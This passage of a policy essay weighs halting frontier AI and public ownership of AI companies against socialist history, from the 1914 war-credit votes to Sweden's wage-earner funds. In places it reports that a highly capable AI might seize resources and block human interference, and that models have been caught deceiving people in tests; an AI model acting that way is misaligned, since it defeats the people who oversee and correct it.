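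The last argument for a halt is that one failure could be final. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They note that developers do not write goals into an AI model but adjust billions of numbers until it performs well in training, so its aims may match the developers' only under training conditions. Whatever its aims, a system much more capable than people would have reasons to acquire resources and prevent interference, and it would be able to succeed. Engineers normally learn from disasters, but AI developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat humanity. If those methods then failed on a stronger system, nobody would survive to correct them.

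Gradualists count on lessons from one AI model carrying over to the next. They mostly should if capabilities grow in small steps, but they may not if the first truly dangerous system is a large jump from its predecessors. Luxemburg had less reason to fear failure, because she expected workers to take power "too early", perhaps several times, and to learn from each defeat how to win. Supporters of a halt have to reject this part of her thinking because they believe no one will get a second attempt.

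### From an open letter to a bill in Congress

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company four months later.

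The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a prohibition with no fixed end date, unlike the earlier six-month pause. It would bar the development of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Bengio signed again, alongside Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

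PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to pause the most powerful general AI systems until companies can build them safely and under democratic control. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and want a treaty that puts powerful AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest that no one should be allowed to hold even nine of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored. They would also outlaw research into more efficient training methods, and they accept that states might have to destroy a data centre whose owner defied the treaty. These measures are extreme, but they follow fairly directly from the belief that one violation could kill everyone.

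American politicians took up the idea in 2026. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a pause on building data centres. According to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, this would allow time for federal rules. On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, and notes that OpenAI released its model Astra the same day.

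The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published with the announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably meet that definition already. The full text, released on 23 September, uses a narrower definition. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

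The pause would apply to any system whose training takes 10^25 or more operations. GPT-4 probably passed that mark in 2023, so the pause would cover every frontier model now in development. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department, have to submit their plans before starting work, and need final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution.

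Judging by the published accounts, the bill's clause on "precursor characteristics" needs clearer drafting. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans systems with such characteristics, which include the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. The difference matters because researchers have already caught existing models deceiving people in tests, so a strict ban on deceptive systems could remove products that millions of people use. Casar, however, says he does not want to pause all AI and is excited about its uses in medicine.

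Neither chamber of Congress has passed the bill. In September, when Republicans controlled both chambers, Fortune judged it unlikely to pass, and even some sympathetic campaigners were reluctant to back it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Giella reports that Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech around the start of December. The bill will lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They will then be in the majority, but President Trump, who treats superintelligence as a race that America must win, could veto it.

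The public may be more ready for a halt than Congress is. According to Giella, voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November elections, and about two in three Americans said in a Politico poll that advanced AI carried at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, and a town that refuses a data centre does not stop a company from building it elsewhere.

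### Forbidding an activity

Supporters of a halt want to stop frontier training, whereas Luxemburg and other revolutionary socialists wanted to seize the factories and run them for everyone's benefit. The socialists needed engineers, managers and willing workers immediately after the revolution, and many revolutions went wrong at this stage. A government that halts frontier training needs none of these people, because it only has to prevent certain computers from being used for training.

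A halt is harder than a revolution in other respects. A revolution can change one country on its own, but a country that halts alone leaves its people exposed to whatever others build. A halt must also last, because a permanent ban on superintelligence could fail completely if one group broke it once, whereas a socialist government that lost a factory to private owners could take it back later. Luxemburg's theory is little help with this problem because she was thinking about how a class takes power, not how states keep each other from using a technology.

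Bans on weapons are a closer precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlawed a whole class of weapons but had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provided for inspections. By 2023, its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. In 1995, states banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war.

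These bans show that rival states can agree to give up a weapon and mostly keep the agreement, especially when inspectors can check. But generals doubted the value of poison gas and germs, and neither earned much money. Frontier AI earns large revenues, and governments expect it to decide which of them is strongest. A state would give up much more by renouncing frontier AI, at least while it believes it can control the systems it builds.

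### The anti-war pledges and August 1914

The usual objection to a halt is that rivals will not stop. Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause for this reason unless it comes with an international agreement. European socialists faced the same problem before the First World War. A strike against the war in Germany alone, for example, would have helped the Russian army.

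The world's socialist parties promised each other that they would all act against war. Their federation, the Second International, met at Stuttgart in 1907 and resolved that if war threatened, workers and their deputies in the countries concerned must do everything they could to prevent it. Luxemburg helped write the passage that called on them, if war came anyway, to work for its quick end and use the crisis to hasten the fall of capitalism. The resolution left each party to choose the means it thought most effective, because the Germans would not commit to a general strike. Delegates from across Europe repeated the pledge at Basel in November 1912, during a war in the Balkans.

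At first the parties kept their word. Hundreds of thousands of Germans joined the Social Democrats' peace demonstrations in the last week of July 1914, and the International's leaders met in Brussels on 29 July and brought forward their next congress, which never took place. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and the next day a French nationalist shot Jaurès dead in a Paris café. On 1 August, the day Germany declared war on Russia, the German party sent Hermann Müller to Paris to find out what the French socialists would do. He told them he thought a German vote for war credits was out of the question, and they replied that they would vote for credits if France was attacked.

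Müller was wrong about his own party. On 3 August its deputies decided by 78 votes to 14 to support the war credits, and the next day the fourteen followed party discipline and voted for them in the Reichstag with the rest. Hugo Haase, who had argued against the credits, had to read out the party's statement that it would not desert the fatherland in its hour of danger. The French socialists voted for their own government's credits on the same day.

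The deputies had several reasons. The Russian mobilisation let them believe that Germany was defending itself against the tsar, whom German socialists had hated for decades. They feared that the government would dissolve the party and seize its property if they refused, and the trade unions had already agreed to call off strikes. Many also felt as patriotic as their neighbours. The last reason is the most troubling for anyone who relies on pledges, because these men had been sincere in 1907 and 1912, but what they wanted changed when the war came.

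Some parties did refuse. *Important Points from Rosa Luxemburg's 'Reform or Revolution?'* (Pickrell, 2023) lists the Russian, American and Italian parties as exceptions, and the Serbian socialists belong with them. But America and Italy were still neutral in August 1914, and the Russian socialists, already persecuted by their government, had fewer legal organisations to protect. The Serbians were the most impressive case, because their two deputies voted against war credits while their country was under attack.

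### Promising to pause if others do

Several AI leaders have made offers that resemble the socialists' pledge. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Such an offer makes sense for someone who thinks stopping alone achieves nothing, but it doesn't require them to do anything until somebody organises the others. By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its own safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

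Whether an offer of this kind can succeed depends on how likely each company thinks the other is to pause. Suppose each of two companies values a joint pause at 3, racing ahead while the other pauses at 2, racing together at 1, and pausing alone at 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival will pause, then pausing is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is the better choice only if *p* is more than one half, so both companies may want a joint pause and still race because neither trusts the other enough.

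Verification could solve this problem by letting each company see that the other has stopped. Verification alone would not be enough if a company valued racing ahead alone at 4 instead of 2. Racing would then be worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* from pausing, so the company would race even if it were certain that its rival had paused. Preventing this would require a penalty as well as verification. The German deputies in 1914 were probably closer to this second case by the time they voted, and better information about the French would not have changed many minds.

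A halt on training is easier to verify than many other promises, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how inspectors might use these constraints. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and developers would keep enough information to prove how they had produced it. Inspectors would check the records from some of the chips against the developers' information, and track chip sales to make sure that nobody built up a secret stock. Much of this would require new hardware or software, and rival states would have to be confident that it would not leak their secrets.

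The scheme also becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, in three years a model trained just under the 10^25 limit will be as capable as one that takes eight times as much computation today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to examine more and more computers. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to stop research into efficient training, although such research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

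An inspector's report that one company or country has resumed training may also lead the others to restart at once. Similarly, in 1914 Germany knew about the Russian mobilisation almost immediately, which made war more likely because German plans depended on moving first. A verified pause therefore needs some agreement about what happens after a breach, and enough time for the parties to respond without racing. They would have the least time if the cheat were close to recursive self-improvement, when even a few weeks' lead might be decisive.

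### The accords of 2026

None of the agreements that governments and companies signed or announced in the autumn of 2026 halts AI development. On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them and a board committee at each company to read the results. The promises are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over it. The text leaves open whether the steps should become law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting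 optimism and self-policing.

The auditors could still help with a later halt, because a company used to outside inspection could more easily prove that it had stopped. For now, their job is to check whether a company's own controls work, so its rivals would not learn from the audits how fast it is training new models.

A lasting halt would need both the United States and China. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban on superintelligence with Xi Jinping, who visited Washington in September. Roll Call reports that in the same week Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The two governments still agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that when the leaders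 met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of shared guardrails without explaining them. The Chinese account of the meeting stressed human control. Neither side has announced a limit on training or a way to inspect the other's data centres, so the talks are at an earlier stage than the socialists' pledge was in 1907.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to warn each other of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". That phrase gives them about as much freedom as the Stuttgart resolution gave the socialist parties. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did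 not sign.

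## The case for changing who owns and controls AI companies

Most plans to slow or halt AI development would leave AI companies under the control of owners who expect to make money by building AI faster. Many socialists expect these plans to fail because they think ownership determines how a company behaves. In their view, the owners will eventually evade any costly rule or get it repealed.

### Why ownership might decide conduct

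Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, and the directors hire and dismiss its chief executive, so an executive who sacrifices too much profit for safety may lose the job. Some AI companies have unusual arrangements that loosen this link, but all of them need investors. A regulator can forbid particular acts from outside, but the company knows its own models better than any regulator does and can look for something profitable that the rules don't cover. It can also spend money lobbying to repeal a rule, and can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

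Recent American policy partly supports this view. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) recounts that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission that advised the president and Congress on AI from 2018, and that executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon sat on it. President Biden's 2023 executive order mainly regulated harmful uses of AI and did not make companies disclose their training data, an approach that Common Wealth argues the large companies had lobbied for. The order was slightly stronger than this account suggests, since it also made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. But Trump revoked it in his first week back in office, so even this light regulation did not survive a change of president.

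Other cases fit the theory less well. British mill owners kept their mills after Parliament limited working hours, and the limits held. Public owners can be careless too. Fortune (2026) recalls how private utilities resisted the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company the federal government founded in 1933 and still owns. The authority outlasted its opponents, but in December 2008 a dike at its Kingston plant failed and released more than a billion gallons of coal-ash sludge. A federal judge later held the authority liable. Ownership probably influences conduct a good deal, but an owner who wants cheap electricity may neglect a dike even without shareholders to pay.

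### Sanders's plan for half the stock

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on public ownership before he proposed the ban on superintelligence. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from his office dated 18 June 2026, describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest American AI companies. The companies would pay the tax in shares, which would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

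The bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets the threshold for the tax at $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Companies would owe the tax 90 days after the bill became law, and new companies would owe it once they reached the threshold. A company with other large businesses, such as Google or Microsoft, would have to split off its AI business, and 90 days is very little time to do that. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, adds that the separated companies could not share directors or hold each other's stock.

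*What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who designed the tax, explains how it could work. Each company would issue new shares to the fund, so existing shareholders would keep their shares but own a smaller part of the company. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to give the fund half, or 50 to give it a third. Taxes do not have to be paid in cash, and in 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect one in oyster shells.

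The government's shares would carry votes. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the government should have as many seats on each board as the private owners, so that it can block decisions that hurt the public. With half the votes, the government could stop the other shareholders' proposals but could not pass its own without their support. This suits people who mainly fear a reckless training run, as long as the decision to start one comes before the board. It is less useful for making a company spend more on safety research.

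A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would go to an AI safety expert and another to a labour representative. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. A long pause in training could easily bring public safety into conflict with financial solvency.

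At June 2026 valuations, the fund would hold about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 per cent a year, or $350 billion, slightly more than $1,000 for each person in the United States. Fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends on that scale, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the stake is large enough that the public would keep its influence despite regular sales. That seems too optimistic. If the fund sold a twentieth of its shares every year, the first sale would leave it with a smaller stake than the private owners, and within ten years its stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent.

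According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Like the proposed ban on superintelligence, it will lapse in January unless Sanders reintroduces it. But In These Times' *All You Fascists Bound to Lose* cites a poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans favoured taking wealth back from AI companies along the lines of his plan, though people who want a share of the money may not want federal appointees voting on company decisions.

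Some people want the state to own AI companies outright. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for taking more than half of their ownership, because executives who predict that their products will destroy masses of jobs can hardly complain of unfairness. Dustin Guastella, in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects that taxpayers may have to rescue the industry when a speculative bubble bursts, and wants any bailout to mean nationalisation. Cooper (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ meeting with tech CEO sparks discussion on public ownership*, calls for full public ownership and workers' control. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. A failed company would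 be much cheaper to buy, but there would also be less reason to control it.

### The Trump administration's interest

Trump also favors public stakes in companies. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) notes that his administration converted federal grants into a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel and secured a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives the government unusual power over that company's operations. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 5 June Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take a stake. World Socialist Web Site's *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (2026) reports that he said his officials had been negotiating a stake in OpenAI for over a year.

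OpenAI has encouraged public ownership on a smaller scale. Altman met Sanders on 3 June and offered to support public equity in general, but objected to a 50 per cent stake. A month later the proposed stake was 5 per cent of each leading company, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July.

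Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard a voluntary stake as closer to a bribe than ownership. They expect it to carry no votes and suspect the companies would get slower regulation in return. This government or the next could also undo a contract without consulting the public. They have a rival plan to defend, but their point about votes is sound. A 5 per cent holding without votes would give the Treasury some income but no say in the company's decisions.

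Even a stake with votes would give the government a conflict of interest, because it would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the federal government also buys from these companies, taxes them and may have to prosecute them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) is more sympathetic, but warns that public ownership would tempt the government to clear away regulations. It prefers AI that a public body builds and runs.

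Some states already own or back AI companies. Modern Diplomacy's *Sovereign AI, but Who Watches the State?* (2026) describes HUMAIN, a Saudi company that runs everything from data centres to language models. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns it and the crown prince chairs it. The United Arab Emirates' government backs an AI investment company and also sets the country's AI rules. India has kept ownership and regulation further apart by giving grants and computing subsidies without taking shares.

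### Would state ownership be democratic?

Socialists disagree about whether any of this would put the public in charge. The economist Cecilia Rikap argues that ownership is not the same as control, and that an American scheme falls into a "nationalist trap" because people all over the world supplied the data. She wants international democratic control and new public institutions. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* presents her argument and agrees with her that the left too often treats democracy as a matter of who holds the stock.

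The first half of Rikap's objection is easiest to see in computing. *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires* (Tortorici and Scholz, 2026) reports that three American corporations own about two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure. A government that owned half of a model developer might still depend on one of these corporations for computers. Sanders's plan partly addresses this problem, because his tax would also cover data centres and computing infrastructure. It does not address the second half of the objection. A Kenyan whose writing helped to train a model would get neither a dividend nor a vote, although a dangerous model could harm Kenyans as much as Americans.

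Other socialists reject the plan more completely. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes AI as a weapon for cheapening labour that would remain one under public ownership. Case (2026), in *Nationalization*, published by the American Communist Party, also rejects the plan. The Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site calls it a bailout that would tie the government to the companies' inflated share prices. Sanders's release says the companies would bear any losses, and his bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts. But if voters came to rely on the dividend, a later Congress would face pressure to keep the companies in business.

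Other proposals would give ownership to bodies other than the state. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) suggests purpose trusts, legal bodies that hold a company for a stated aim and put that aim before profit. Several trusts with different aims could coexist, so one bad election would not put all of them under the same person. Tortorici and Scholz favour cooperatives because they think public agencies have lost too much money and expertise to carry out a transformation. Both ideas would spread power more widely than nationalisation, but neither has an obvious way to get a frontier company away from shareholders who do not want to sell.

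### Landemore's citizens' assembly

Control can also change without a transfer of shares. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the companies and national governments. Organisers of such assemblies usually choose ordinary people by lottery so that the group resembles the population. The members hear experts, deliberate and make recommendations.

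The two authors compare the AI race to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and a hunter leaves to catch a hare only after losing faith in the others. Two companies that both want a joint pause but race out of distrust are in this position, and the authors think the American and Chinese governments are too. If this is right, nobody has to force the players to slow down, but they need a reason to trust each other.

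Trust requires both a way of checking and an observer whom every party believes. Embedded evaluators could do the checking, but the companies choose them and set the limits they would judge against, which is unlikely to reassure a rival government. The assembly is meant to provide the credible observer. Neither checking nor a credible observer will be enough for a party that would rather win the race.

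National citizens' assemblies have had mixed results. Ireland's assembly recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but after it reported in 2020 his government weakened or dropped many of them. The Irish assembly succeeded because a parliament and an electorate took up its advice, and a global assembly would have no parliament or electorate to do that.

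### Gorz's non-reformist reforms

André Gorz set out the idea of non-reformist reform in *Strategy for Labor* (1964). He called a reform reformist if it stays within what the existing system can comfortably absorb. A non-reformist reform starts from what people need and takes some decision-making power away from those who hold it. In one of his examples, a government can reach a target for new homes by subsidising private builders, which leaves landowners and builders as strong as before. It can also take over the land and build the homes itself, which, unlike the subsidies, makes the next reform easier.

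Gorz's distinction gives a fairly simple test for AI. Does a measure give lasting power to someone other than the present owners?

| Measure | Who gains power | How the owners could take it back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety framework, a company's published promise to match its safeguards to its models' abilities | Nobody outside the company | Rewrite the framework | Fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Inspectors who can look and report | End their access, unless a law protects it | Fails if voluntary, passes weakly as law |
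| Licensing | A public agency that can refuse permission | Win over the agency or get the law repealed | Passes |
| Public stake with votes | A public fund that can block decisions from inside | Persuade a government to sell the shares | Passes |

The first row is consistent with Green (2021), who found in *Technology Ethics in Action* that technology companies had absorbed voluntary ethics into their own incentives. He thought the main question was who gets to define what "ethics" requires. A safety framework is more specific than most ethics principles, so outsiders can at least notice when the company weakens it. Noticing lets them complain about the change but doesn't give them the power to prevent it.

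Licensing can change who controls an AI company without changing who owns it, which is a problem for the view that only ownership counts. An agency that can refuse a licence has more control over a training run than a shareholder with 5 per cent of the company. Governments sometimes have such control without a licensing system or a stake. For example, Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention that directives from the executive branch forced Anthropic to take its model Fable offline at short notice. A public stake has the advantage of covering decisions that the licence's drafters did not anticipate.

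A measure can pass the test without making AI safer, since whoever gains power may want faster AI. Whether a measure lasts is also a matter of degree, because any legislature can repeal a licensing law or sell a public stake. Such reversals have happened in both Sweden and France.

### Sweden's takeover by steps

Swedish unions came up with the most carefully designed plan for gradually taking over private companies. Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the Swedish Trade Union Confederation, had helped devise its policy of equal pay for equal work across companies. The policy held wages down in the most profitable companies, whose owners kept the difference. In 1975 he and two colleagues proposed that larger companies issue new shares each year, worth 20 per cent of their profits, to wage-earner funds controlled by unions. The money would stay in the company for investment, but the workers would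 own a growing part of the company.

Suppose a company's yearly profit is a fraction *r* of the value of its shares. Each year it issues the fund new shares worth 0.2*r* of the existing ones, which shrinks the private owners' stake to 1/(1 + 0.2*r*) of what it was. After *n* years they hold 1/(1 + 0.2*r*)^*n* of the company, so the fund reaches half when (1 + 0.2*r*)^*n* = 2, or *n* = ln 2 / ln(1 + 0.2*r*). Assuming steady profits and no other new shares, this takes 35 years at a profit rate of 10 per cent and slightly less than 18 years at 20 per cent.

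The union congress adopted the idea in 1976. Sweden then held elections every three years, so in a company making a 10 per cent profit the plan would have had to survive at least eleven of them. The Social Democrats lost the first, in September 1976, after governing almost continuously for 44 years. Nuclear power probably hurt them more than the funds did, but employers made the funds the main target of a long campaign. They argued that the plan would put union officials on both sides of the bargaining table and give ordinary workers nothing they could sell or spend. Many union members were lukewarm about the plan for the same reason.

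By the time the party returned to office in 1982, it had lost most of its enthusiasm for the funds. Tens of thousands of people marched against them in Stockholm in October 1983. When parliament passed the law that December, a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, at his seat writing a rude rhyme about the funds.

The law kept little of Meidner's plan. Companies paid a tax on profits above a certain level and a small payroll levy, and five regional funds used the money to buy shares on the stock exchange. Each fund had to stay below 8 per cent of the votes in any listed company, so the five together could not reach a majority. Payments were due to stop after 1990. The funds ended up owning a few per cent of the stock market. A centre-right government abolished them after winning the 1991 election, and the Social Democrats did not bring them back when they returned to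 power in 1994.

Sweden's experience suggests that a gradual state takeover of AI companies would give the owners years of warning while they still have most of their power. Meidner's formula would work particularly badly for AI companies, because it makes companies issue shares only when they earn a profit, and some frontier developers have lost money for years while becoming enormously valuable. Sanders's tax avoids both problems by taking shares at once.

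Advocates can reply that Sweden abolished a version so weak that few people had a reason to defend it, and that a yearly payment to everyone would give people one. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenues, paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, and cutting the payment is politically risky there. A payment would probably help the plan survive, but it would make the plan worse as a safety measure. If a pause in training halved the value of the companies, Sanders's dividend would eventually fall by about $500 a person, giving voters who might have supported the pause a reason to oppose it.

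### France from 1981 to 1983

France tried to change ownership quickly. François Mitterrand, a Socialist, won the presidency in May 1981, and by the following February his government had nationalised five large industrial groups, two financial companies and nearly forty banks. The Constitutional Council made it pay the shareholders more before the nationalisations could go ahead. The government also took control of the main steelmakers. In the same months it raised the minimum wage, lengthened paid holidays and shortened the working week, expecting higher spending to bring down unemployment.

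France's trading partners were cutting back on spending at the time. French consumers bought more imports, prices rose faster than in Germany, and the government had to devalue the franc in October 1981, June 1982 and March 1983. Mitterrand then chose to cut spending so that France could stay in the European Monetary System, which tied the franc to other currencies. The state kept the companies it had nationalized but told them to make a profit, and steelworkers at state-owned companies lost their jobs. After the right won the parliamentary election of 1986, it began to sell the companies.

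When the French state owned the banks and much of heavy industry, foreign competition still limited much of what it could do with them. Similarly, a state that took over its AI companies would end the race between them but would still face other states. It might even race harder, because a government wants AI for its army as well as for revenue. If the government wanted a slowdown, it could agree to one with China more easily than several private owners could.

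Defenders of nationalisation answer that the crisis was caused by the spending programme, not by the newly nationalised companies. The companies' record gives this some support. Most of the industrial groups had been struggling in 1981, and the majority were profitable again by the middle of the decade, after the state put in new capital. Defenders can also argue that France was a medium-sized economy with a weak currency, whereas the United States has most of the leading AI companies and could set its own pace. This argument holds for customers and investors but is weaker for China, whose best open models are only months behind.

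### The Bolshevik seizure

The Bolsheviks took power in November 1917 promising workers' control. A decree that month gave elected committees the right to supervise their employers, and many went further and ran their factories. By June 1918 the government had nationalised all large industry, and Lenin was demanding that workers obey individual managers. He had already closed the elected Constituent Assembly, in which his party had won about a quarter of the vote. In 1921 the party rejected a proposal from its Workers' Opposition to let the unions run the economy, and banned organised factions among its members.

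Writing in a German prison in 1918, Luxemburg praised the Bolsheviks for daring to take power but warned that without elections and a free press, a few dozen leaders would rule in the workers' name. The factories changed owners, as she wanted, but the workers lost most of their say in how to run them.

A state that seized advanced AI could concentrate power further than Lenin did. Lenin needed people to run the railways, fight in the army and keep the records, and they could refuse. Strikes in Petrograd and a sailors' revolt at Kronstadt helped push him into economic concessions in 1921. A government whose AI systems did much of this work would have less to fear from refusal. The danger would be greatest if the government took over AI companies in an emergency, when few people would ask who would supervise it.

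Advocates of public ownership reply that the Bolsheviks were fighting a civil war in a country with almost no democratic tradition, while the United States would act by statute and through its courts. They also point out that leaving AI with its present owners concentrates power in people nobody elected. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) go further in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, arguing that public stakes in companies can strengthen democracy. These are reasonable replies to someone who wants no change, but they support Sanders's plan better than full nationalisation. With half the shares in private hands and a commission divided between the parties, a president could not easily direct an AI company alone. The commission is the weaker safeguard. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare it to the Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates independently of the White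 House, but since 2025 Trump has dismissed members of several commissions that Congress had meant to protect in much the same way.

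## Whether reforms add up or the aim is dropped

The Swedish Social Democrats scaled back their own plan for wage-earner funds after employers had campaigned against it for years. In *Capitalism and Social Democracy* (1985), Adam Przeworski examined three choices socialist parties had faced since the nineteenth century: whether to take part in elections, whether to rely on workers alone, and whether to reform capitalism or abolish it. He argued that each choice left a party with fewer options for the next.

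### How each choice narrowed the next

Socialist parties in the 1890s ran for parliament, though many anarchists advised them to stay out and prepare for a revolution. Workers wanted shorter hours and sickness pay soon, and a party that boycotted elections could not win these by law. Taking part changed the movement. Workers who had marched and gone on strike together now mostly voted every few years for people who acted on their behalf. Unions dealt with wages and parties with laws, and the two often wanted different things.

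Winning an election also takes a majority, and industrial workers were a majority of voters almost nowhere. Suppose they make up 40 per cent of the electorate, and a party that speaks only for workers wins 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. That gives it 35 per cent of the vote, about what the German party won in 1912. If it appeals to "the people" instead, it might win 42 per cent of everyone else but only 65 per cent of the workers, because a party that talks less about class gives a Catholic miner less reason to put his class before his church. It then has 51 per cent and can govern, but almost half its voters are not workers, and some of them own shops or farms.

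A party with these voters has to deliver benefits before the next election. It can raise pensions within a year, but a plan to take over industry may frighten owners into halting investment and lead to job losses long before it brings any gains. Przeworski also stressed that workers' future wages depend on investment, which owners fund largely from profits. A government that wants high employment therefore has to care about profits, even if it hopes to abolish them one day.

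He did not regard this as betrayal, and thought social democrats had done about as well as their circumstances allowed. But the choices were less binding than his account implies. Britain's Labour Party won votes well beyond the working class in 1945 and still nationalised about a fifth of the economy. The Swedish unions put forward Meidner's plan as late as 1975.

### Kautsky's theory and Michels's officials

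Part of the German Social Democratic Party's (SPD) move away from revolution happened without anyone choosing it. In 1893 Kautsky described the SPD as a revolutionary party but not one that makes revolutions. He expected capitalism to break down on its own, so the party's job was to recruit, educate and wait. This theory kept both wings together, because radicals could look forward to the revolution while union leaders bargained over wages. It also meant that nobody had to check whether the daily work was bringing socialism closer. Ignaz Auer, the party's secretary, told Bernstein that reformism was something to practise without talking about it.

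The revolutionary language had some practical effect. Before 1914 the party's deputies usually voted against the national budget, and the party stayed out of coalitions. But Kautsky's theory put the decisive moment in the future, which made it easy to postpone any decision that might get the party banned.

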